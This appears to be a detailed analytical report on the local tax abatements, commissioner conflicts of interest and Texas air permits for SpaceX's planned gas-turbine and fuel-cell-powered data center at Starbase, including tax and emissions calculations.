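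### Whether the tax code bars the abatement

Section 312.204(d) of the Tax Code is stricter. It bars a city tax abatement for property "owned or leased by a person" who sits on the city's governing body or on its zoning or planning board, even if that person discloses the interest.

The rule does not appear to cover a member's employer. The owner is SpaceX, or whoever holds title to the site, and a company cannot sit on the City Commission. Working for the company, or even holding some of its shares, does not make Peden and Buss owners of its land, because a corporation's property belongs to the corporation. The legislature could have covered employers, as it did in Chapter 171 through an income test, but the tax provision has no comparable test.

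Texas Attorney General *Opinion No. JC-0236* addresses what happens to an existing abatement when the property's owner wins a seat on the city council. The legislature later added a sentence to the law that lets such an owner keep the abatement.

The rule could still apply if a commissioner, or a member of a Starbase zoning board, owned or leased part of the 444 acres. No report suggests that anyone does. A commissioner who rents a house from SpaceX in Starbase Village would not trigger the rule, because it covers only the property that the member owns or leases, and the house is miles from the site.

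### The arguments about the commission

The city has said little about the coming vote, and its officials declined to comment to Giella. Its general defense is that it "is separate from the private company", as Myers told Planning Magazine when he was city administrator. He said people often confuse the two. They are legally separate, and Starbase has its own budget and staff and must meet in public. Its residents also knew where Peden and Buss worked when they elected them.

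Critics argue that the separation means little when the same people work for both the city and SpaceX. In 2025, the commission had already backed SpaceX's applications for state tax refunds for a rocket factory called GigaBay and two launchpads. Each application could bring the company up to $3.75 million. Kasia Tarczynska, an analyst at Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that tracks business subsidies, questioned whether SpaceX employees should be nominating SpaceX's projects. She also argued that a subsidy for a project already under way is "a simple giveaway", because it cannot have influenced the decision to build.

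Her argument about timing may apply to the data center. If the 3,000 construction jobs that SpaceX describes are at the site, the company started work before Starbase had approved any tax break. SpaceX could answer that the abatement will influence how much it spends there over the next decade, and the state agency that runs the refund program considers it legitimate to support companies already in Texas. But the commissioners would need to test that answer, and two of them work for SpaceX.

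Disclosure is also a weaker safeguard in Starbase than in most cities. It works partly because voters who learn of a conflict can remove the official. In Starbase, most voters appear to have ties to SpaceX themselves, and many people with reasons to object live outside the city and cannot vote there. Chapter 171 has no provision for a city where voters have much the same conflict as the commissioners.

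### Records that would show whether the commissioners followed the rules

There is no public confirmation that the commissioners have filed affidavits for this vote or earlier ones. The Texas Tribune requested any affidavits from the city while reporting on the 2025 refund applications, but had received no answer when it published its story on 29 January 2026. Peden and Buss did not respond to its questions. The affidavits may have been filed, though producing them would have been an easy way to answer the criticism.

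The key records for the 9 December vote are affidavits from Peden and Buss that name SpaceX and describe their interest in it. The clerk's stamp should show that both filed before the vote. The exception depends on filings for "the same official action", so affidavits from 2025 would probably not be enough, and the new ones should cover both the abatement and the Chapter 380 agreement. Wallace should either file an affidavit or be able to show that neither she nor a close relative has a substantial interest.

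The minutes or recording should show how each commissioner voted, which would matter if a court had to decide whether the measure could have passed without one commissioner's vote. In autumn 2025 the city's meetings page had an agenda and a packet of documents for each meeting but no minutes, so anyone checking may have to ask the clerk for them. The deed to the site and any leases on it would show whether section 312.204(d) applies.

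## Property tax breaks from the city, county and schools

Any property tax break the Starbase commissioners approve on 9 December can apply only to the city's own tax. Several other taxing units also tax land around the Port of Brownsville, including the county, a school district and a college district. Most of them can grant abatements under the same chapter of the Tax Code as Starbase, but school districts, which levy the largest tax, cannot.

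### How a Chapter 312 abatement works

Under Texas's *Property Redevelopment and Tax Abatement Act* (Chapter 312), the governing body of a city or county must adopt guidelines for abatement agreements and pass a resolution electing to take part before it can abate any tax. It must also hold a public hearing on the guidelines and post them on its website. The guidelines last two years, and changing them during that time takes a three-fourths vote. In Starbase, all three commissioners would have to agree, so if the guidelines did not fit the deal, Lois Wallace, who does not work for SpaceX, could block a change. A company that meets the guidelines has no right to an abatement, or even to have its application considered.

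The land must also lie in a reinvestment zone. To create one, a city normally holds a separate hearing and must find that the planned improvements will still benefit the city after the tax break ends. Starbase's commissioners can skip the hearing and the finding because the site is in the Cameron County Enterprise Zone, and land in a state enterprise zone automatically counts as a reinvestment zone.

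The public must then get at least 30 days' notice of the meeting. The notice must name the owner and the applicant, identify the zone, describe the improvements and estimate their cost. Starbase posted its notice 33 days ahead. The law does not require a notice to state the value or length of the tax break, and Greenwood found that this one leaves out both.

The other taxing units are entitled to more detail than the public. The city must send them a copy of the proposed agreement at least seven days before signing it. If the commissioners intend to sign on 9 December, the county should have received the terms by 2 December. But the agreement can still be valid if the city fails to send the copy.

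A majority of the governing body's members must approve the agreement at a regularly scheduled meeting, so two votes are enough in Starbase. The city and the owner then sign a contract that exempts only new value. The Texas Comptroller's *What is a tax abatement?* gives the example of a business that expands its property, raising its value from $500,000 to $800,000. The taxing unit can exempt up to $300,000, and the business keeps paying tax on the rest. SpaceX's site had almost no taxable value while it was empty, so nearly everything the company builds there would count as new value. The contract can also cover equipment that SpaceX brings in later, such as computers.

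The exemption can last no more than ten years, but the parties can choose to start it once the project is running instead of when they sign.

According to the state comptroller's guide, the property should rise in value during those years, so the taxing unit collects more once the exemption ends. A data center's value may well fall instead, because computer chips lose most of their value within a few years. A ten-year exemption could cover almost the whole taxable life of the first machines. Afterward the city would tax the buildings, the aging turbines and any newer equipment SpaceX had installed.

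Every contract must provide for recapture, meaning the owner repays the lost tax if it fails to build what it promised. The owner must also let the city inspect the property and must certify each year that it is complying. A contract can also require repayment if the owner misses a jobs target or the property falls short of a promised value, but it doesn't have to. SpaceX would therefore have to repay tax for breaking a promise of 500 jobs only if the commissioners wrote that into the contract and their successors enforced it.

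Chapter 312 keeps an applicant's descriptions of its equipment and business activities confidential until the parties sign an agreement.

### What the Chapter 380 agreement could add

The second agreement on the agenda could give SpaceX money as well as tax relief, because *Tex. Local Gov't Code Section 380.001* covers grants and loans of public money.

Chapter 380 doesn't have the ten-year limit that applies to abatements, so once the abatement ran out, Starbase could collect property tax from SpaceX and pay some or all of it back as a grant. The city could also refund its share of sales tax, which the Texas Tribune reports it has already listed as help it might offer in the enterprise zone. It could also provide roads, water lines and extra inspectors, or the agreement could commit SpaceX to pay for some of these.

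The terms are not public, so it is unclear which of these the commissioners have in mind. According to the Texas Comptroller, cities must report such agreements to the state within 14 days and could face a $1,000 penalty if they don't. If Starbase signs on 9 December, its report is due by 23 December.

### The county's vote

SpaceX applied to Cameron County for an abatement on 15 October 2026 and revised the application on 9 November. It asked for a 100 percent exemption for ten years. In exchange, it would have made annual payments to the county in place of some of the tax (Marigny, 2026, *Cameron County rejects SpaceX tax break request*). SpaceX had reached a similar arrangement with Grimes County for a proposed chip plant (Quartz, 2026).

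Approval seemed likely at first. Six days before the vote, *SpaceX's old tax breaks in Cameron County expired last year* (Mosbrucker-Garza, 2026) reported that the company was expected to receive a second decade of tax breaks. The commissioners court was to approve a public notice on 17 November, then hold a hearing and a final vote by 29 December.

The court discussed the request for several hours in closed session on 17 November. It then voted 3–2 against issuing the notice, a split that Mosbrucker-Garza calls unusual. Without the notice, the county could not hold the December hearing or vote on an agreement.

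County Judge Eddie Treviño Jr. and Commissioner Joey Lopez voted to go ahead. Edwards reports that Lopez said he wanted to "review numbers" before anyone decided, and that the request was now "dead". Lopez was defending a second meeting, where the commissioners would have seen more of the financial terms. He did not say he would have voted for the tax break.

None of the main reports includes an explanation from the three members who voted no. The court has five members, so one of the three must have been Sofia Benavides, whose precinct includes Starbase. The Border Chronicle's *Who Pays for Brownsville’s Industrial and Tech Boom?* describes residents who oppose abatements because, they say, the incentives enrich billion-dollar companies while local people bear the burden of growth, pollution and strained public services. County leaders answer that the tax breaks attract jobs.

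In its application, SpaceX promised about 500 permanent jobs, in addition to the $24 billion of spending and the $13.8 billion of taxable value in the first year. Marigny reports an estimate of about 5,550 more jobs during construction.

The commissioners had no general objection to large tax breaks. Five months earlier they had approved one worth $211 million for Saronic Technologies, a defense company considering the Port of Brownsville for a $3.2 billion shipyard, the Texas Tribune (2026) reports. Saronic would get 95 percent off for 20 years. (Chapter 312 stops at ten, so the second decade presumably depends on some other power, such as the county version of Chapter 380.)

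The two requests differed in ways that could have mattered. Saronic promised 10,000 jobs over ten years, or about $21,000 in lost tax per job. SpaceX's exemption would have cost the county about $117,000 per permanent job in the first year alone, before counting any payments from the company. The county was also trying to attract Saronic, whereas SpaceX had already moved the site into Starbase and applied for an air permit. It is reasonable to doubt that a county tax break could still change SpaceX's plans.

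SpaceX defended its proposal in a statement on 19 November, arguing that agreed payments would give the county a steadier income than ordinary property tax, which would rise and fall from year to year because a data center's computers lose value quickly. It also warned that the vote could cause tax rates to fluctuate.

The point about depreciation is sound, and a county that based its budget on the first year's tax would run short of money later. But a steady payment is a good deal only if it is large enough. The tax on $13.8 billion would be so high at first that the county could collect it for a few years, save part of it, and still end up with more than a modest fixed payment would provide. SpaceX's proposed amounts were among the terms due for review at the second meeting, so the public cannot compare them with the tax.

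The company said it was still interested in talking to local governments and did not announce that it would cancel or move the project. It could apply again. When a city abates tax on land inside its limits, Chapter 312 allows the other eligible taxing units there to do the same, and in an enterprise zone they have 90 days to sign. The site is no longer in Brownsville, so Starbase would make the city's decision. If Starbase approved an abatement, the county, the college district and the port could waive their taxes too.

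If Starbase signs its agreement on 9 December, the 90 days will end on 9 March 2027. The county would have to issue a new 30-day notice by about 7 February to vote in time.

A county agreement signed in 2027 would probably be worth less to SpaceX than one signed in 2026. The exemption covers only increases in the property's value after 1 January of the year of signing. The land was empty at the start of 2026, but the starting value for a 2027 agreement would include any buildings and other fixed improvements that SpaceX had completed by 1 January 2027. That may be why the county had planned its hearing for the last days of December.

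### The tax on $13.8 billion

Texas property tax rates are in dollars per $100 of taxable value, so each 10 cents of the rate comes to $13.8 million a year in tax, based on SpaceX's estimate.

Starbase's latest property tax rate is hard to establish. In August 2025 the city was considering 50 cents per $100 of taxable value, according to KRGV's *Starbase city leaders to discuss property tax rate* (2025). KRGV also reports that the city expected a little over $4 million in property tax that year from about $778 million of taxable property, which implies a similar rate. The much lower figure of 18 cents from the city's first weeks was only the minimum it needed to repay its loan from SpaceX.

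Rates for the other taxing units appear in a December 2025 application to the state by Texas LNG Brownsville, which plans to build a gas export terminal at the port. The terminal would be closer to the coast than SpaceX's site, so the two may not be in all the same taxing districts. SpaceX's site could be in the Brownsville school district instead of Point Isabel's, and the emergency services district may not cover land that was inside Brownsville until August. The table is therefore an estimate of the first year's tax, based on SpaceX's own valuation.

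| Taxing unit | Rate per $100 | Tax on $13.8 billion | Can it grant a Chapter 312 abatement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of Starbase | $0.50 | $69.0 million | Yes |
| Cameron County | $0.4244 | $58.6 million | Yes |
| Texas Southmost College District | $0.1118 | $15.4 million | Yes |
| Emergency services district | $0.0627 | $8.7 million | Yes |
| Brownsville Navigation District (the port) | $0.0256 | $3.5 million | Yes |
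| Point Isabel school district, operations | $0.6798 | $93.8 million | No |
| Point Isabel school district, debt | $0.0505 | $7.0 million | No |
| South Texas school district | $0.0492 | $6.8 million | No |
| **Total** | **$1.9040** | **$262.8 million** | |

On these figures, Starbase acting alone could waive about a quarter of the bill. SpaceX would still owe about $194 million for the year, including the $58.6 million that the county declined to consider waiving. Even if the county and the three smaller units also granted full abatements, the company would owe about $108 million in school taxes.

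The city's $69 million is probably more than SpaceX would save there. A full year's tax on the project would have been 13 times Starbase's proposed 2025–26 budget of $5.3 million. With that much new property, the city would probably cut its tax rate. A rate of less than 4 cents per $100 would have raised the entire $5.3 million, and SpaceX would have owed about $5 million of that for the project. The city will need a larger budget if the project brings new roads and fire protection, but it seems unlikely to need $69 million a year.

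The city commissioners also set the tax rate, so they could give SpaceX most of the same relief by keeping the rate low. An abatement is more secure for the company because a future commission could raise the rate but could not easily cancel a ten-year contract. The county's choice is harder because it serves hundreds of thousands of residents and $58.6 million would be a significant sum in its budget.

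### School taxes

School districts could once grant abatements too, but the legislature has barred them from signing new ones since 1 September 2001. Texas pays for its schools with local property tax and state money, and the state makes up much of the difference when a district has less property to tax. The state would therefore have covered much of the revenue a district lost by waiving a company's taxes.

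The state now runs a separate program under the Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation Act (JETI), which took effect in 2024. A company applies to the state comptroller, and the governor and the school district must agree. For ten years, the district then taxes only part of the project's value to fund its operating costs. The program usually cuts the taxable value by half, or by three-quarters in a federal opportunity zone, a low-income area where investors also get federal tax advantages. The company still pays the district's tax for repaying debt in full.

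In its application, Texas LNG Brownsville says it expects its terminal to have a market value of about $3.47 billion in 2031. The school district would charge operating tax on only $867 million of that, and on none of the terminal's value during construction. If SpaceX's whole project qualified on the same terms, its first-year school operating tax would fall from $93.8 million to about $23.5 million.

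The power plant is more likely to qualify than the data center, but neither is certain to. JETI covers power plants that can raise or lower their output on demand, as gas turbines can, but the state might object that a plant built for its owner's computers does not provide a utility service. The act's list of eligible projects does not name data centers, so SpaceX would have to argue that its data center belongs in a broader category, such as critical infrastructure or high-tech research. Much of the $13.8 billion is probably for computers, so SpaceX would save far less if only the power plant qualified.

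The size of the project would not be an obstacle. In Cameron County the minimum is $100 million of investment and 50 jobs.

SpaceX might have more trouble meeting another requirement, to show that the tax limit is a compelling factor in its decision to invest in Texas. Texas LNG Brownsville argued that its parent company could put the money into Louisiana, where a sister project has a full ten-year exemption, and said it had not yet committed to building in Texas. SpaceX says its project has already created 3,000 construction jobs, which makes a similar argument difficult. There is no public sign that SpaceX has applied.

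### SpaceX's earlier incentives in Cameron County

SpaceX's first tax break from the county dates from August 2014, when the company chose Boca Chica for its launch site. The commissioners agreed to waive ten years of county taxes in return for an $85 million investment and 300 jobs, according to Fox Business' *SpaceX launch site project in far South Texas*. The county judge at the time withheld the details of a related economic agreement until SpaceX had signed it.

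The state also contributed. *SpaceX Signs Agreement with Texas for Brownsville Spaceport* (Boucher, 2014) lists $2.3 million from the Texas Enterprise Fund, which the state uses to attract companies, and $13 million for a county corporation to build infrastructure for the spaceport.

SpaceX eventually far exceeded its promises. It had only about 300 staff at the site in 2020. By 2024, according to figures it gave the county, it had more than 3,400 and had invested about 35 times what it originally promised. The Texas Tribune reported in January 2026 that county officials also credit the company with putting more than $13 billion into the local economy between 2024 and 2026 and supporting more than 24,000 jobs. Part of the $13 billion must have been a forecast, since 2026 had barely begun.

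It is impossible to say how much of this growth the abatement caused, because SpaceX also wanted a remote site near the equator with open water to the east, which few places in the United States offer. Still, the county gave up relatively little. Even in 2025, the abatement's final year, county tax on all the taxable property in Starbase would have been only about $3.3 million at the rate in the table. The exemption SpaceX requested this autumn would have been worth nearly 18 times as much in its first year, for about one-seventh as many permanent jobs as the site had in 2024.

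In 2025, Starbase backed state sales tax refunds worth up to $3.75 million each under the Texas Enterprise Zone Program, which rewards investment in poor areas. The governor's office accepted the $506 million GigaBay factory into the program in September. Starbase nominated the $480 million launchpad expansion in November, and the state had not announced a decision by late January 2026.

To collect the money, a company inside an enterprise zone must give at least a quarter of the new jobs to zone residents or economically disadvantaged people. SpaceX told Starbase's commissioners that it had hired 500 people for GigaBay between April and mid-September 2025, nearly all of them county residents. That is good evidence that the jobs exist, though most of the hiring came before the state's approval. Will Ramirez, a former auditor in the comptroller's office, told the Tribune that the program had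 created jobs that would not otherwise exist and that the state checks every claim thoroughly before paying.

The data center could be a candidate for the same program. SpaceX has promised 500 jobs, the same number it promised for each of the two earlier projects, and $24 billion is well above the $250 million minimum for the largest refunds. Local incentives determine a quarter of an application's score, so a tax abatement from Starbase would help. But if SpaceX put $24 billion into the site over several years, another $3.75 million would cover less than a week's spending. The company has not said that it will apply.

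## State air permits for the turbines and fuel cells

SpaceX's power plant needs a state air permit, and Starbase has no say in whether the company gets one. TCEQ issues air permits throughout Texas, under state law and most of the federal Clean Air Act. When SpaceX's consultants filed for the gas turbines on 8 September 2026, Brownsville had already released the site and Starbase may not have annexed it yet, but the application did not depend on whether the land was in a city.

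Cities also have little power to add their own air rules. In 2016 the Texas Supreme Court struck down key parts of a Houston ordinance that let the city enforce air standards itself. Even if Brownsville had kept the land, it could not have blocked the permit.

TCEQ approved the turbines on 16 November. Three days earlier, SpaceX had applied to install fuel cells with nearly six times the turbines' capacity. That application appears to still be pending.

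### Four routes to an air permit

Texas has four main ways to authorize a new source of air pollution, and they differ greatly in how much public notice they require before construction starts.

The least demanding state air permit is a permit by rule. TCEQ publishes conditions for a common type of small source, and an operator who meets them needs no individual review, although some must register. In *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, Simon (2026) found that data centers across Texas were starting up thousands of pollution sources with no public notice or environmental review, probably under permits by rule.

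A standard permit is also pre-written, but it can cover much larger equipment. The company registers, pays a fee and shows that its plant meets the conditions, and TCEQ staff check the application. The public can comment when the agency writes the permit, but usually not when a company registers to use it, and people who live beside the plant may hear nothing in advance. TCEQ held a public meeting and an extended comment period before adopting one such permit in January 2025, according to *Revised Back-up for Commission Approval for Adoption of Air Quality Standard Permit* (Chism, 2025).

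For a case-by-case permit, TCEQ's engineers study the particular plant and decide what controls it needs. The company must publish a notice in a newspaper, post signs at the site and let the public read the application. After the technical review, the company generally publishes a second notice with the agency's preliminary decision. Neighbors the plant would affect can ask for a contested case hearing, which resembles a trial.

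Federal major-source review is the most demanding route. It applies to a new plant that could emit at least 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant, or 100 tons for some kinds of plant, including those that make steam to drive a generator. The company must use the best available control technology and model how its emissions would affect the surrounding air. When NRG proposed a gas plant near Grandview, TCEQ's *Notice of Receipt of Application and Intent to Obtain Air Permit* (2026) listed applications for a state permit, a federal permit and a federal greenhouse gas permit. In 2020, TCEQ told NRG to publish the preliminary decision on another plant and put the draft permit in a public place.

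| Route | Public notice of each plant | Hearing | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit by rule | Usually none | No | Days to weeks |
| Standard permit | Usually none | No | Often about a month |
| Case-by-case permit | Usually two rounds | Neighbors can ask for one | Several months or more |
| Federal major-source review | Two rounds | Neighbors can ask for one | Often a year or more |

The quick routes can take less than a month. Deceleration's *'Largest Power Project' in U.S. Brings Record-Setting Pollution Permit to West Texas* quotes a researcher who found that many gas plants for data centers, with capacities up to 500 megawatts, got their permits within a month. One developer applied on 23 December to install 206 gas generators near San Antonio, totaling 519 megawatts, and received its permit on 14 January.

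The slower routes let neighbors request a hearing, but TCEQ can refuse. Residents of Blue, a small town east of Austin, requested one on the 1.2-gigawatt Sandow Lakes plant. The commission denied the request and issued the permits at the same meeting, after what the residents' spokesman described as 45 seconds of discussion.

### Which standard permit SpaceX used

SpaceX registered for a standard permit. TCEQ has two similarly named standard permits for power generation. The older one is the Air Quality Standard Permit for Electric Generating Units. The newer one, the Air Quality Standard Permit for Natural Gas Electric Generating Units, took effect on 30 January 2025.

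SpaceX used the older permit, according to The 956 Report's account of the filing. It could not have used the newer one, TCEQ's *Air Quality Standard Permit for Natural Gas Electric Generating Units* (2025), which covers only engines and "may not be used to authorize boilers or turbines". The newer permit also allows no more than six engines at a site and 400 hours of operation a year, which suits backup generators better than a power plant that runs all day.

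SpaceX chose a standard permit, which carried a $900 fee and did not require it to publish a notice of its application. Residents could learn about the plant before its approval only because The 956 Report obtained the registration.

### The 35 turbines and their replacements

The registration covers two sets of turbines, one after the other. SpaceX would start with 35 mobile units of four models and later replace them with eight larger, permanent ones. The 956 Report lists the rating of each model, and the totals follow from those figures:

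| Turbine | Number | Megawatts each | Total megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova TM2500 (Plus) Gen 6 | 6 | 25.4 | 152.4 |
| GE Vernova TM2500 (+G4) Gen 8 | 2 | 27.4 | 54.8 |
| Mitsubishi FT8 | 9 | 27.1 | 243.9 |
| Solar SMT-130 | 18 | 16.48 | 296.6 |
| **All temporary turbines** | **35** | | **747.7** |
| **GE Vernova 7E (permanent)** | **8** | **88.56** | **708.5** |

The mix of models suggests that SpaceX took whatever mobile turbines it could get quickly. The company gave TCEQ no dates for starting construction, starting operation, or replacing the temporary turbines with permanent ones. Manufacturers have a backlog of turbine orders into the early 2030s, so the temporary units could stay for years unless SpaceX has already secured the permanent ones.

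SpaceX gave a data-processing code as the site's main industry, but it also entered a code for electric power generation under a different classification system and described its primary business as "Power Generation". The data-processing code could matter again when TCEQ considers the fuel cells.

### The limit on nitrogen oxides

The permit limits the turbines to 248.86 tons a year of nitrogen oxides (NOx), pollutants from burning fuel that help form ozone and fine particles. That is 1.14 tons below the 250-ton major-source threshold. If the turbines emitted the full permitted amount at a steady rate all year, they would emit 1.14 tons in about 40 hours.

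Companies can legally accept a cap just under the threshold, and often do. Federal rules classify a plant by what it could emit if it ran at full capacity all year, unless an enforceable limit holds it to less. SpaceX avoided the major-source review by accepting the cap. If the turbines exceed the cap, the company will have violated its permit, and regulators could argue that it should have gone through the federal review before building the plant.

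The cap is strict for a plant of this size. Spread over a year of full-time output, it works out as follows:

- **Allowed emissions:** 248.86 tons × 2,000 pounds = 497,720 pounds.
- **Electricity from the 35 turbines:** 747.74 megawatts × 8,760 hours = about 6.55 million megawatt-hours.
- **Average rate:** 497,720 ÷ 6.55 million = about 0.076 pounds per megawatt-hour.

For the eight permanent turbines, which would generate slightly less electricity, the same cap allows about 0.080 pounds.

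The older standard permit has a looser NOx limit. A TCEQ technical summary lists it as 0.14 pounds per megawatt-hour for units in East Texas that run more than 300 hours a year. It is unclear whether Cameron County counts as East Texas for this purpose. At that rate, SpaceX's 35 turbines would emit about 459 tons of NOx a year if they ran full time, so the company needs the lower rate mainly to stay below the federal threshold.

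An average of 0.076 pounds means roughly 2 parts per million of NOx in the exhaust. Modern gas turbines typically produce 9 to 25 parts per million, even when they mix fuel and air carefully or inject water to cool the flame. To get down to 2, an operator normally needs selective catalytic reduction. This equipment sprays ammonia into the exhaust, and the ammonia reacts with NOx on a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. It would have to remove about 80 to 90 percent of the NOx. The diagram in SpaceX's filing includes an exhaust treatment step, which is consistent with a catalyst.

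The catalyst works poorly until it is hot, so a turbine emits more NOx per megawatt-hour during startup. Some unreacted ammonia also escapes into the air, where it can help form fine particles.

SpaceX could also meet the cap by generating less power. With that many turbines, the company may plan to keep several in reserve. If the plant averaged 500 megawatts over the year, it could emit up to about 0.114 pounds per megawatt-hour and still comply. At the standard permit's limit of 0.14 pounds per megawatt-hour, it could average only about 406 megawatts.

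To show compliance with an annual cap, an operator adds up its emissions for the most recent 12 months and updates the total every month. It can measure the emissions with continuous monitors in each exhaust stack, or estimate them by testing the stacks at several power levels and multiplying the results by the amount of fuel the turbines burn. TCEQ's newer permit for gas engines uses stack tests and fuel records. News reports on SpaceX's permit do not describe its monitoring terms, which matter because the margin is less than half of 1 percent and a small measurement error could hide a violation.

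### Abbott's pause and the approval

About two weeks after SpaceX filed, Governor Greg Abbott ordered TCEQ to stop issuing permits for data centers. Edwards reports that the pause was to last while ERCOT, which runs the state's main power grid, collected information on how data centers would affect the grid. The pause was due to end on 10 December, according to *SpaceX (NASDAQ: SPCE) Wins Texas Air Permit 24 Days Early* (Scott, 2026).

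Thomas, whose company checks the state's permit database every day, saw no approvals of data center gas plants for almost two months. Then, in the days around 16 November, TCEQ approved 2.9 gigawatts of these plants, including SpaceX's turbines. Scott counts eight permits for power generation on 16 November alone, three of which went to SpaceX. It is unclear what SpaceX's other two permits cover.

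The approvals came less than two weeks after the election of Gina Hinojosa, who wants a longer pause. TCEQ did not announce in advance that it was resuming environmental permits. The first major report, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026), appeared the next day. The environmental group FracTracker Alliance obtained SpaceX's permit through a public records request.

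Public Citizen called it a "lame-duck data center rush". Kathryn Guerra, a Public Citizen advocate who used to work for TCEQ, accused the agency of trying to "quickly and quietly move data center air permits forward", Scott reports. TCEQ said it resumed its normal reviews after learning that ERCOT had gathered the information it needed.

Both accounts could be true. Abbott had tied the pause to ERCOT's work, so ending it when that work was complete made sense. But the agency could have told the public before approving the permits, and Hinojosa's victory gave developers and Abbott's administration an obvious reason to hurry.

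The early restart may have made little difference to SpaceX's approval. If the pause had run until 10 December, TCEQ would still have had 40 days to approve the turbines before Abbott left office, and it often handles such registrations within a month. The early restart matters more for other applicants. Thomas found 38 similar permits pending and estimated that TCEQ could approve another 6 to 10 gigawatts before Hinojosa takes over.

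The pause was also poorly suited to this plant. SpaceX does not plan to connect it to the Texas grid, according to Scott, so ERCOT's information would have had little bearing on whether to approve the plant.

### Whether SpaceX started building too early

SpaceX appears to have started installing turbines before it had a permit. Scott reports that environmental groups filed a complaint with TCEQ on 13 November alleging that construction had begun. Thomas reached the same conclusion from satellite images.

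The company replied that federal law lets such turbines run for up to a year without a permit, but this defense is weak. TechSpot's *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center* reports that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed that temporary turbines are not exempt from the Clean Air Act, after xAI relied on a similar local rule in Memphis. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, on the company's turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, also reports the EPA's position that operators need a state permit in advance.

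Federal law requires an operating permit for a plant that can emit 100 tons or more of a pollutant, and generally gives the owner a year after startup to apply. SpaceX's turbines are over that threshold. However, the operating permit is separate from permission to build, so the one-year period would not excuse early construction.

Texas's own rules may give SpaceX a better defense. Under a standard permit, a company can start construction 45 days after TCEQ receives its registration if the agency has not objected, unless that permit sets a different period. For SpaceX, the 45 days would have ended around 23 October. It is unclear whether Abbott's pause suspended that period, or exactly when the installation began. SpaceX does not seem to have made this argument in public.

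The approval allows the company to continue, but TCEQ could still fine it for any earlier violation. There is no public sign that TCEQ has done so.

### The fuel cell application

The turbines are now the smaller part of SpaceX's plans for the site. On 13 November the company applied to TCEQ for an air permit for about 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells made by Bloom Energy, a California company. Together with the turbines, they would bring the site to about 5 gigawatts, half of Musk's company-wide goal for 2027.

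Bloomberg made the application public on 30 November, and TechCrunch reported on it the next day. *马斯克想把AI送上太空，却先在地球上打起了环保“算盘”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, summarizes the TechCrunch report and compares it with the September filing.

The facility's purpose is to train an AI model for Starmind, SpaceX's planned network of data center satellites, according to the application described in *SpaceX Permit Details Planned 4.3-Gigawatt Bloom Energy Fuel-Cell Installation* (EconoTimes, 2026). The computers in Texas would use the same specialized chips as the satellites, according to *SpaceX хоче забезпечити центр обробки даних Starmind "брудною" енергією* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on one from TechCrunch. SpaceX would train models on the ground and run them in orbit. The fuel cells would power only the computers on the ground, and EconoTimes notes that the application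 does not establish that they would supply all of the site's electricity.

A fuel cell makes electricity from natural gas without a flame. Bloom's cells work at several hundred degrees Celsius, and inside them heat and steam break the gas down into hydrogen and carbon monoxide. On the other side of a thin ceramic layer, oxygen from the air picks up electrons and becomes charged. It then passes through the ceramic and combines with the hydrogen and carbon monoxide to form water and carbon dioxide. This releases the electrons, which flow back through a circuit outside the cell as electric current.

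The process produces very little NOx because most NOx forms when nitrogen and oxygen from the air react in a very hot flame. SpaceX expects more than 13,000 fuel cell units to emit a combined 57 tons of NOx a year. At full output, that is about 0.003 pounds per megawatt-hour, roughly one twenty-fifth of the turbines' rate. The units would also emit 188 tons of volatile organic compounds, which help form ozone, and 245 tons of carbon monoxide.

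Fuel cells still turn the carbon in the gas into carbon dioxide, probably well over 10 million tons a year if all 4.3 gigawatts ran full time. Carbon dioxide does not count toward the 250-ton threshold that makes a plant a major source.

Speed may matter as much to SpaceX as pollution. Bloom expects to be making 4 to 5 gigawatts of fuel cells a year by the end of 2027, about twice its current rate, according to Сизов. SpaceX's project alone would take around a year of that output, a long wait but possibly shorter than the one for new turbines.

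The coverage does not identify the type of permit SpaceX requested. It cannot be TCEQ's newer standard permit, which covers only engines. A permit by rule is unlikely, because Texas generally caps emissions of volatile organic compounds at 25 tons a year for sites that use one without public notice. That leaves the older standard permit or a case-by-case permit. The 245 tons of carbon monoxide, 5 tons under the threshold for federal major-source review, suggest that SpaceX designed the project to avoid that review. Under the older standard permit, the public would probably get no formal notice of a plant nearly six times the size of the first.

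### Whether the turbines and fuel cells count together

The turbines and the fuel cells each stay just below the major-source threshold of 250 tons a year, but together they would exceed it. Their combined NOx emissions would be about 306 tons a year. Their combined carbon monoxide emissions would almost certainly exceed the threshold too, because the turbines would need to emit only 5 tons to push the total over.

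TechCrunch reported that eight of the original 35 turbines would stay on the site and emit 244 tons of NOx a year, which 凤凰网科技 contrasts with the filing. TechCrunch's account is very unlikely, because the 35 temporary turbines share a cap of 248.86 tons and the other 27 would have less than 5 tons between them. Even the eight largest have a combined capacity of only about 217 megawatts, and at 244 tons their emission rate would be more than three times the average that the cap allows. The 244-ton figure fits the eight permanent turbines much better. Using it instead of 248.86 would lower the combined NOx total to 301 tons, which is still over the threshold.

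The turbines and the fuel cells are very probably a single source under federal rules, which combine equipment that has the same owner or operator, belongs to the same industrial group and stands on the same or adjacent land. SpaceX applied for the permits for both, and they would stand on the same tract. The industrial group depends on the first two digits of the site's industry code. SpaceX gave the turbines a data-processing code, and fuel cells that power a data center would naturally have the same one. If the company gave the fuel cells a power-generation code instead, regulators could still group them with the computers they serve.

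SpaceX argues that the two projects are "economically independent" and that TCEQ should not combine them. This argument better fits the separate legal question of whether two additions to the same source count as one project. Under an EPA policy published in the Federal Register, regulators combine additions that are substantially related, technically or economically.

The distinction matters because equipment added to a site below 250 tons generally needs major-source review only if the addition would reach 250 tons by itself. SpaceX could therefore accept that the site is one source and still avoid the review, as long as the turbines and the fuel cells are separate projects. After that, the site would be a major source, and much smaller additions could trigger a federal review.

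SpaceX's position has some support. According to TechCrunch, the turbines would power a data center with conventional AI chips, while the fuel cells would power computers with the chips designed for Starmind. If each group has its own power supply and could operate without the other, the two projects may be independent in the sense the EPA's policy requires.

But SpaceX has described the site to local governments as one project. Starbase's hearing notice covers a single power plant and data center, and *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells* (Walton, 2026) identifies the fuel cells as the power supply for that same $24 billion data center. SpaceX filed the two air applications only 66 days apart. If the company planned, financed and sought tax breaks for the turbines and fuel cells together, it will struggle to show that they are economically independent. TCEQ can ask for SpaceX's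 contracts and construction plans, which would be better evidence than the public descriptions.

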